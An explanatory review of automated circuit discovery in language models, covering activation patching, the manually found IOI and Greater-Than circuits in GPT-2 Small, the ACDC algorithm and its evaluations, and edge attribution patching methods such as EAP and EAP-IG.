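# Automated circuit discovery in language models: from manual interpretability to reusable tools

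## What a circuit is and how one is found by hand

Automated circuit discovery is the use of software to find the parts of a neural network that produce one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well, but it does not reveal the algorithms those weights implement. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments on small models. Since 2023 they have tried to turn that work into tools that others can run on new models and behaviours.

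### The model as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer reads from it and adds to it.

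Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each position up to that point, and copies "values" from the positions that match strongly. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately and consists of neurons, which switch on for some inputs and write a fixed vector when they do. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits. GPT-2 Small, the model in most early circuit studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

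Because every component adds its output to the same stream, the input to a late component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. With heads and MLPs as nodes, GPT-2 Small has about 11,000 edges, or about 32,000 if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

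A node can also be smaller than a head or an MLP, such as a single neuron, but single neurons make poor units of meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, describes neurons as polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads are also polysemantic. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept is active only rarely, and that the concepts then have to share neurons.

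For this reason some tools use features as nodes, where a feature is a direction in the activations that stands for one concept. To find features, researchers train a second, wider network to reconstruct the model's activations with only a few units active at a time. Transcoders, which replace MLP layers, are one example. Running the model on these reconstructions makes it less accurate. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 reduced its language modelling performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The early manual studies used only heads and MLPs as nodes.

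### Activation patching

Researchers learn which nodes matter for a behaviour by changing a node and measuring the effect on the output. In activation patching, they replace a node's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of these techniques for non-experts, describes the basic experiment, which uses two prompts and three runs.

For example, the model should complete the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the correct completion becomes "John". The measure is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

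1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activation of every node. "Mary" scores 15.0 and "John" 12.0, a logit difference of 3.0.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. "Mary" scores 12.5 and "John" 14.5, a logit difference of −2.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with its saved value from the clean run, and let everything downstream recompute. "Mary" now scores 13.5 and "John" 14.0, a logit difference of −0.5.

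The two prompts lie 5.0 apart and the patch closed 1.5 of that gap, so the head carries a share of

(−0.5 − (−2.0)) / (3.0 − (−2.0)) = 1.5 / 5.0 = 30%.

Repeating the third step for each node gives a map of where the model handles the difference between the prompts. The shares may not add up to 100%, because when one head acts through another, both shares include the same effect.

The swap can also go the other way, with a corrupted activation placed into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction denoising and the reverse noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a node is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the node is necessary for it. Suppose a later node works only if heads A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A alone achieves nothing because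 B is still corrupted, so denoising misses both heads. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough on its own, noising misses both, because the intact head still supplies the signal.

A patching result also depends on what the two prompts have in common. A head that signals "a name comes next" behaves identically on both prompts above, so it scores zero even though the model could not do the task without it. The logit difference is selective in the same way, because it cancels the effect of any component that raises both names equally. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the other usual measures because components add to logits roughly linearly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. However, the model is usually confident in the wrong answer on a corrupted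 prompt, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery.

Patching a node changes everything downstream of it. To test a single edge, researchers use path patching, in which only one chosen target receives the new activation and the rest of the model receives the old one. This shows whether a head affects the output directly or through another head.

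Ablation removes a node's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on some other prompt. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they used averages. The noise may arise because later nodes rely on an earlier node's average output as a constant. Ablation is also the standard way to test a finished circuit. Researchers ablate every node outside the circuit and measure how well the remaining nodes do the task. The closer the result is to the full model's, the more faithful the circuit. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit, so a smaller value means a more faithful circuit. Later researchers dispute how much such scores depend on the type of ablation.

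### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known manual circuit comes from the same study by Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research. Their task, indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences like the one about Mary and John. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. For the corrupted prompts, they kept the templates but used three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar and removes any correct answer.

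They started at the logits and worked backwards. Using path patching from each head straight to the output, they identified a few heads in the last layers. Three of these strongly raised the logit difference, and at the end of the sentence they attended mostly to "Mary". The researchers suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name mover heads.

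To learn why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, the team used path patching again, this time into the name movers' queries. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John). These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", and their output reduces the name movers' attention to John. The output carries two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. The team separated them with specially built prompts and found that position matters more.

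Other heads must supply the position of the first "John" because the S-inhibition heads do not attend to it. Duplicate token heads do this directly by attending from the second "John" back to the first. Induction heads do it indirectly. Previous token heads first copy information about "John" onto the word after it, and the induction heads, active at the second "John", match on that copy. Together, the heads detect the repeated name, suppress it and output the remaining name.

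Two more classes of heads complicate this account. To check that they had missed nothing, the team ablated all the name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally do little of this work, compensated. The team called the eight strongest "backup name mover heads" and suggests that they result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Because of these backups, ablation makes the main heads look less important than they are. The last class, negative name mover heads, lowers the score of the name it attends to, perhaps because this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. Leaving these heads out can inflate a circuit's score, so that it seems to match or even beat the full model while still missing many of the helpful heads.

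The full circuit has 26 heads in these seven classes. Its logit difference is 0.46 lower than the model's, so it keeps 87% of the performance. Wang and colleagues thought this test, called faithfulness, was too weak by itself and added two others. Minimality requires every node in the circuit to contribute, and all 26 heads passed, though some contribute as little as 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to still agree after the same nodes are ablated from both. They did agree when the nodes were chosen at random, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one.

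The explanation correctly predicted a failure. If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, adding a sentence that also repeats "Mary" should make it favour the wrong name. With such a sentence added, GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". The MLPs remained largely unexplained. The team did not study them closely, but ablating all of them after the first layer destroyed the behaviour. IOI is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because its single-token answer is easy to score.

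### The Greater-Than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) applied the same methods to a task that depends mainly on MLPs. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small tends to predict two-digit endings above 32. Because many endings are correct, a logit difference between two tokens would not suit the task. The paper instead used the total probability of years after the start year minus the total probability of the rest, and the model averaged 81.7% on this measure. The corrupted prompts changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, so that any node relying on the start year would now raise the probability of years that are too early.

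Path patching showed that attention heads in the middle and later layers carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLPs raise the probability of later years. No single neuron makes the comparison. In the one MLP examined neuron by neuron, the ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of it. The probability difference was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the original, when everything outside the circuit ran on corrupted input, and −36.6% when only the circuit did.

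The circuit is also active on some prompts that were not used to find it. It helps the model complete price ranges, but it causes errors on other prompts. Given "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses the same circuit to predict years after 32, although the start year should be earlier. A faithfulness score on the original prompts could not have revealed the circuit's effects on these other prompts.

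### The workflow, and where it needs judgement

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) found that these studies and several similar ones followed a common sequence of steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the model, whether into heads and MLPs, single neurons, or components at each token position. Then they patch repeatedly, usually from the output backwards, and discard whatever makes no difference. They interpret what remains, and often repeat the process with different prompts or smaller units. Conmy and colleagues consider the reliance on manual inspection a major obstacle to work on larger models. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates only the patching step.

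Patching is the natural step to automate, because once the earlier choices are fixed it consists of repeating a yes-or-no test. The earlier choices are harder to automate. A researcher has to notice a behaviour that suits the method. Hanna and colleagues, for example, excluded every year that GPT-2 normally reads as one token, such as "1700", because the model could not be expected to predict it as two. The researcher also has to design corrupted prompts that remove only the relevant information, and this choice determines which components patching can detect.

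Interpretation depends most on the individual researcher. The copying test for name movers and the special prompts that separated identity from position were both one-off experiments, each built around a guess about particular heads. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the workflow as a pipeline and likewise finds that researchers rely on intuition and custom experiments at this stage, and that their papers usually present only the final explanation, without the failed guesses. The review also criticizes the first step, because researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes circuit discovery look easier than it is. It adds that a circuit that matches the model on average over a task can match it poorly on individual prompts. The review concludes that fully automating the present pipeline would still not yield satisfactory explanations, which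 limits what any of the later tools can achieve by speed alone.

### Manual analysis of a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the manual approach on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It has 5,120 attention heads (80 layers of 64), compared with 144 in GPT-2 Small. They studied how the model names the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 26%, about chance with four options, while the large one scores 68%, so they could not have used a smaller model instead.

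The basic techniques carried over. Since the logits are a sum of contributions, the team could calculate every component's direct effect on the answer without separate runs. Of more than 5,000 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's accuracy on the six subjects tested. The team grouped the heads by what they attend to. The most informative group, the "correct letter" heads, attends to the letter of the right answer and copies it to the output.

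These 45 nodes are only the end of the circuit. The team gathered preliminary evidence about what feeds into them but did not identify the rest. Its account of the correct letter heads is also partial. The heads seemed to track something like "the nth item in a list". But the team had derived a simplified version of them from ordinary questions, and when it replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, that version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the team could not satisfactorily explain why. Even these partial results required the team to extensively redesign code first written for small models. Lieberum and colleagues call the manual work "very labor intensive" and urge future researchers to automate as much of it as possible.

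### What a reusable tool has to add

In a one-off study, the same people choose the prompts, read the attention patterns and decide when the explanation is good enough, so they can leave many of their decisions unstated. A tool for others has to turn those decisions into settings that users can see and change: the metric, the corrupted prompts, the type of ablation, the size of the nodes and when the search stops. Users also have to be able to run the tool on a new model without rewriting its code.

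Compute also matters more. Chinchilla has about 13 million edges with heads and MLPs as nodes, so a search that needs one patched run per edge, which is feasible for GPT-2 Small, becomes infeasible. A user who did not do the analysis also needs reason to trust the result. The IOI study shows that a faithfulness score alone is not enough, so the tool should also test for missing components and check that a second run, or a slightly different set of prompts, gives a similar circuit. If the tool also labels the parts, each label should imply a prediction that can be checked on new prompts, as Lieberum and colleagues did with random letters.

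## ACDC: automating the search for connections

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) is Conmy and colleagues' algorithm for automating the patching step of the manual workflow. It tests the edges of the graph one at a time and returns those that made a difference. The user still makes the earlier choices and interprets the result.

### The algorithm

ACDC takes four inputs: a graph G of the model, a set of clean prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ (tau), which sets how much damage a removal may do. To measure damage, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. Here the two distributions are the next-token predictions of the full model G and of the circuit H:

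D(G‖H) = Σ p_G(t) · log( p_G(t) / p_H(t) )

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and ACDC averages the result over all the prompts.

Before the search, ACDC runs the model once on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation. To remove an edge, it patches only that edge with the stored corrupted value.

1. Set H equal to the full graph G.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
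3. Take the next node v in this order.
4. Take the next node w that has an edge into v, going from later layers to earlier ones.
5. Remove the edge from w to v on trial, call the result H_new, and run it on the clean prompts.
6. If D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) is less than τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
7. Return to step 4 until v has no untested edges, then to step 3. When no nodes are left, return H.

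ACDC works backwards from the output, as researchers did by hand. This order also lets it remove whole branches. Once ACDC has removed every edge out of a node, nothing that node computes can reach the output, so all the edges into it pass the test in step 6 and ACDC removes them too.

Step 6 compares H_new with the current circuit, which has already lost some edges. Each removal may therefore worsen the metric by almost τ, and these changes can add up to far more than τ over a whole run.

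### A run worked by hand

Suppose a model has an input, a head A, a later head B and an output. For simplicity, we omit the direct edge from input to output, which leaves five edges. The KL values below are invented. The full graph starts with a KL divergence of 0.

| Edge tested | KL without it (τ = 0.10) | Rise | Decision | KL without it (τ = 0.05) | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
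| B → output | 0.90 | 0.90 | keep | 0.90 | 0.90 | keep |
| A → output | 0.04 | 0.04 | remove | 0.04 | 0.04 | remove |
| A → B | 0.70 | 0.66 | keep | 0.70 | 0.66 | keep |
| input → B | 0.12 | 0.08 | remove | 0.12 | 0.08 | keep |
| input → A | 0.95 | 0.83 | keep | 0.70 | 0.66 | keep |

With τ at 0.10, the circuit is a chain of three edges, from the input through A and B to the output. Its KL divergence is 0.12. This is above τ because the two removals added 0.04 and 0.08, each of which is below τ. With τ at 0.05, removing the edge from the input to B would increase the divergence by more than τ, so the edge stays, and the circuit has four edges and a KL divergence of 0.04. The last row differs between the runs because at τ = 0.10 clean information can enter only through the edge from the input to A, whereas at τ = 0.05 B also receives some directly from the input.

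The algorithm doesn't determine which of these two circuits is the right one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had to make this choice for five Pythia models on a copying task, with no manual circuit for comparison. They tried 11 values of the threshold τ between 0.01 and 0.000001, discarded any value if another gave a smaller circuit with lower KL divergence, and picked one of the rest for each model. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two or three. The circuits they used to select the thresholds had KL divergences of 0.24 to 0.50, at least 150 times τ.

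### Rediscovering known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC mainly by checking whether it would return circuits that people had already found. On the Greater-Than task, with 100 prompts and τ at 0.01585, it kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and together they covered all five of its component types. The result is better evidence that ACDC avoids wrong edges than that it finds all the right ones, because the manual circuit has 262 edges in the version Conmy's team coded for comparison, and ACDC returned about a quarter of them.

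For IOI, the team used 50 prompts from a single template. With τ at 0.0575 and each head treated as one node, the search took 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. It returned nine heads, which were enough to complete the task and were all among the 26 in the manual circuit, but it missed the negative name mover heads. These appeared when the team lowered τ to 0.00398 in a larger graph with separate query, key and value inputs, where ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. That circuit also included many heads absent from the manual circuit, and the comparison cannot show whether they are mistakes or parts the manual study missed.

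Heimersheim and Janiak found a third circuit by hand in a small four-layer model. It predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. They had identified the important heads and suggested which edges linked them, but had no software to test the edges. ACDC returned 34 edges, compared with 37 in the suggested circuit. It recovered the five main heads and showed where another head belonged, which the two researchers had later added because it improved performance.

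The two docstring circuits match closely, but neither does the task well by itself. The full model has an average logit difference of 0.48 in favour of the right variable. The suggested circuit scores −1.6 and ACDC's version −1.7, so both give a wrong variable the higher logit on average. When Conmy and colleagues lowered τ to 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges and the logit difference rose to 0.58. Agreement with a published circuit is weak evidence that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

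### Comparison with two pruning methods

To compare ACDC with other methods, the team treated circuit discovery as classifying each edge as inside or outside the canonical circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of the canonical circuit's edges that a method keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Lowering τ raises both. Plotting one rate against the other over many thresholds gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the method's performance in one number. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5. The team drew the lines between points pessimistically, which lowers the scores.

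The other two methods come from research on pruning, which removes parts of a network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Subnetwork Probing, by Cao, Sanh and Rush, gives every component a mask value between 0 and 1 and trains all the values together by gradient descent. The objective rewards good performance and penalizes components that stay switched on. The weight of the penalty, λ, controls how much of the network is removed, as τ does in ACDC. After training, the method rounds each value to 0 or 1. For the comparison, Conmy and colleagues changed the method to train the masks on KL divergence and to replace masked activations with corrupted ones instead of zeros.

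Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), by Michel, Levy and Neubig, does no search. It gives each component C a score and keeps the k highest. In the version that Conmy and colleagues adapted, the score is

I_C = average over prompts of | (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x) |

where C(x) and C(x′) are the component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts and F is the metric. The gradient ∂F/∂C(x) gives the sensitivity of the metric to small changes in C's output, so multiplying it by the actual change estimates the effect of a patch without running one.

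The five reference circuits came from IOI, Greater-Than, docstring and two tiny transformers. The tool tracr compiled these transformers from written programs, so their circuits are known exactly. One computes the proportion of "x" tokens so far in a list, and the other reverses a list. The first four columns of scores come from patching with corrupted activations and the last from patching with zeros. The metric is KL divergence for the language tasks, except in the column marked "task metric", and squared-distance error (L2) for the compiled models, whose outputs are not probabilities.

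| Circuit | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP | ACDC, task metric | ACDC, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Proportion (compiled) | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Reverse (compiled) | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | – | 1.000 |

With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC scores highest on all three language tasks. Scoring edges gives it some advantage, because the other two methods choose nodes and then keep every edge between them, but ACDC also led on these tasks when Conmy and colleagues scored nodes instead. Its results on the compiled models are less strong. They count the list-reversing model among ACDC's wins, although HISP scores well above ACDC on that model in their table.

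ACDC's lead on the language tasks also depends on the choice of metric. When the team replaced KL divergence with each task's own metric, ACDC fell behind both other methods on Greater-Than and IOI. The well-known Greater-Than run with 68 edges used the task metric, under which ACDC's AUC was 0.461. A particular threshold can still produce a good circuit when the AUC is low, but a user with no canonical circuit to check against would not know which threshold that was.

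### The induction test and the reset networks

These scores depend on the quality of the reference circuits, so the team added a test that doesn't need any. It used induction, in which a model completes a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A B ... A". The model had two layers with eight attention heads each, no MLPs and 305 edges, and the team tested it on 40 passages of web text, each 300 tokens long. They ran each method at many settings and plotted each circuit's KL divergence on held-out text against its number of edges. Among circuits with more than 20 edges, ACDC gave a slightly better trade-off between KL divergence and circuit size than the other methods.

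A low KL divergence does not prove that a circuit is real, because a method that can choose from enough subgraphs may find one that imitates the right output by accident, even in a network with no mechanism for the task. To check for this, the team built reset networks by shuffling the query, key and value weights within each layer, along with any MLP biases. This destroys what the network has learned but keeps properties such as the average size of the activations. The team then tested whether each method could find a subgraph of the reset network that matched the original network's predictions. Success would show that the method can match those predictions without finding a real mechanism.

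All three methods reached much lower KL divergences on the trained network than on the reset one, so all of them were detecting something real. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing also improved the match on the reset network when they patched with zeros, and Subnetwork Probing did so to some extent with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist. The control tests only for false circuits, not for parts of a real circuit that a method misses.

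ACDC also contributed to one new analysis at the time, Mathwin and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They chose the important word positions by hand and gave each its own nodes. The resulting circuit passed information about the name through an MLP at the word "is", which simpler tools would not have revealed. They then confirmed the result manually by checking the attention patterns in ordinary runs of the model and doing further path patching.

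### Where the search fails

ACDC misses the negative heads in IOI because of the test in step 6. If the metric is the logit difference, removing a negative head improves the score, so the test always allows the removal. No threshold recovered the negative heads in the runs that maximized logit difference. KL divergence works better because it measures any departure from the full model, including an improvement, but these heads have such a small effect that ACDC keeps them only at very low thresholds.

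Maximizing logit difference also favours circuits that score higher than the model they are supposed to explain. Conmy and colleagues also tried matching the model's logit difference instead, but this was unstable. During one run of a modified early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the known IOI circuit scores 3.55. They recommend KL divergence as the least flawed of the metrics they tried, except on the docstring task, where the task metric worked better.

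The choice of corrupted activations matters as much. On the two compiled models, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with corrupted prompts. On IOI, using zeros instead of corrupted prompts lowered its AUC from 0.869 to 0.539. The corrupted prompts did poorly on the compiled models even after the team scrambled the position information. Without that change, ACDC would have removed every component that depends only on a token's position, because positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. A user studying an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which type of patching works better on it.

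Redundancy is a problem for any method that removes one edge at a time. The team built a toy model in which an MLP switches on if either of two heads does. ACDC tests the edge from one head and removes it, because the other head is enough to keep the output unchanged. The edge from the other head is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. ACDC therefore recovers only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order of testing. HISP found neither head, and Subnetwork Probing found one along with several irrelevant nodes. The backup heads in IOI suggest that trained language models contain similar arrangements. Order also affected the induction experiment, where the team got better results by testing each layer's heads in ascending order, the reverse of its usual practice.

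Conmy and colleagues also question the canonical circuits they used to evaluate ACDC. The researchers who found those circuits reported gaps in their understanding, and the circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. Turning a published circuit into a list of edges required further guesses. For Greater-Than, the published description includes every earlier connection to the queries of certain heads, which would have made up more than half of the circuit, so the team included only the connections from early MLPs. An AUC of 0.85 against such a list could reflect errors by ACDC, errors in the list, or both. Because ACDC misses components and is sensitive to settings, the team claims only that it automates part of the patching step.

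### The cost of one pass per edge

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, and each pass also takes longer in a larger model. The tests are hard to run in parallel because each one starts from the circuit the previous one left. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) also identifies the number of edges as the limit on ACDC's scalability.

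In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that their full-precision ACDC run on IOI in GPT-2 Small took 99 minutes, or about 0.2 seconds per edge. At that speed, testing the 13 million edges of Chinchilla would take about four weeks. A real run would take longer, because Chinchilla has hundreds of times more weights than GPT-2 Small and each pass through it is slower.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders released AutoCircuit, a library that runs ACDC much faster than the official code. The official code slows down considerably when the circuit keeps many edges, while AutoCircuit takes the same time however many edges the circuit keeps. They showed this on a two-layer model with only half a million parameters.

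PAHQ (per-attention-head quantization) reduces the time and memory each pass needs by storing most numbers less precisely. Models in these experiments normally use 32 bits per number. Wang and colleagues found that converting everything to 8 bits makes ACDC much less accurate, lowering its AUC on IOI from 0.98 to 0.53. The smallest step in their 8-bit format is 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, and ACDC often has to detect changes in the output smaller than that, which round to zero. Small contributions also disappear when the model adds them to larger numbers in the residual stream.

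PAHQ relies on ACDC testing only one edge at a time. It keeps 32 bits for the attention head at the start of that edge, 8 bits for all other heads and 16 bits for the remaining components. Because the order of testing is known in advance, the program can load the precise weights while the low-precision calculations are still running. On IOI, PAHQ cut the run time from 99 minutes to under 21 and memory use from 6.23 to 4.24 gigabytes, with an AUC of 0.96. The loss in AUC was larger on the docstring task, where it fell from 0.95 to 0.89.

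Wang and colleagues also ran PAHQ on GPT-2 XL, the largest model of that family. The circuit they found had a KL divergence of 0.88, but they could not say how much accuracy PAHQ had lost because ordinary ACDC required too much computation to run for comparison. They acknowledge that PAHQ does not solve the scaling problem. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so slightly more than doubling the nodes cancels a fivefold speed-up, even before counting the extra time each pass takes.

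Gradient methods avoid the separate passes by estimating the effects of all edges together, and *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes ACDC as needing substantially more computation than they do. Bayat Makou and colleagues still chose ACDC for their Pythia study because, in models with more than 160 million parameters, its circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a leading gradient method kept 2–15%. They had to use AutoCircuit because the official code failed on Pythia in preliminary tests. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and about 81,000 edges, and the whole extraction took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited how many thresholds and repeat runs they could try.

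## Edge attribution patching: faster search by approximation

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests, while edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges from three passes in total. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, built EAP on an approximation that Neel Nanda had proposed for patching experiments. Like HISP, EAP multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the metric, but it does this for single edges instead of whole components. It uses one slope for the whole distance from the clean activation to the corrupted one, even when that distance is large.

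### The formula and its cost

For an edge from node u to node v, the attribution score is

s(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, x_v is the total input to v, and L is the metric. The gradient ∂L/∂x_v comes from the clean run and gives the slope of L for each entry of x_v. Suppose the output of u has two entries, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3). The score is (0 − 2) × 0.5 + (1 − 1) × (−0.3) = −1.0, so EAP predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the metric by 1.0.

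If the metric is the logit difference, a negative score marks an edge that helps the model and a positive score marks one that works against the right answer. On IOI, edges out of the name mover heads had mostly negative scores and edges out of the negative name movers had mostly positive ones. Some authors, including Seth and colleagues, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, which reverses every sign. This does not affect which edges EAP selects, because EAP averages each edge's scores over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top k. Ranking by absolute value also means EAP can keep the negative name movers, which ACDC misses when its metric is the logit difference.

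EAP needs one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, one on the clean prompt, and one backward pass for the gradients. A single backward pass is enough because the input to a node v is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes. A small change to that sum has the same effect on v whichever edge it comes from, so all edges into v share one gradient. For GPT-2 Small, this takes three passes per prompt pair instead of about 32,000.

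Syed and colleagues tested EAP on IOI, Greater-Than and docstring, using the canonical circuits as the reference. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. However, EAP's scores for individual edges on the docstring task correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. The biggest errors came from edges that start at the model's input embeddings, where the metric changes nonlinearly between the clean and corrupted activations. The ranking can still be useful if most unimportant edges score close to zero. Running ACDC on only the edges that EAP had kept gave better results on the docstring task than EAP alone, and the team recommends running EAP first and then ACDC.

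EAP cannot use KL divergence, the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC. Before any patching, the KL divergence between the model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value. The slope at a minimum is also zero, so every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used each task's own metric instead.

### When the slope is flat

The same problem can affect a single edge under any metric. Suppose the metric depends on an activation x through f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. If x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect has a size of 1. But the slope at x = 3 is 0, so EAP estimates (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 and would discard an edge that the behaviour depends on entirely. Using the slope at the corrupted end, which is 1, would overestimate the effect, giving it a size of 3.

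Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts. They borrow the idea from integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. Their method, EAP-IG, uses the score

s(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂x_v

The sum runs over m blended inputs, which lie 1/m, 2/m and so on of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. With m = 5, the values of x in the example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at the first and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. Ten steps give −0.9 and a hundred give −0.99. As m grows, the estimate approaches the correct value of −1, because a third of the path lies below x = 1 and the average slope therefore approaches 1/3.

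This exact recovery does not extend to every edge in a real model. EAP-IG blends the token embeddings at the input and the model computes everything after them, so an activation deep in the model may not move in a straight line between its two values. Using more steps gives a better estimate of the average slope along that path, but not necessarily the true effect of patching the edge. A variant called EAP-GP chooses its path by following the model's gradients instead of a straight line, which takes about twice as much computation according to Seth and colleagues.

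Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which in theory makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because the blended inputs give outputs that differ from the clean one, so the slope is no longer zero. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of each edge on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They measured faithfulness on a scale from 0, the model's performance on corrupted prompts, to 1, its performance on clean prompts, and looked for circuits that scored at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

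EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. The gap was about 0.1 on Greater-Than and at least 0.2 on naming the country of a given capital. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. Its top 100 or 200 edges contained no connected path from input to output. EAP had given a low score to an edge the circuit needs, the one from the input embeddings to the first MLP. IOI was harder for both methods. With the logit difference as the metric, their circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

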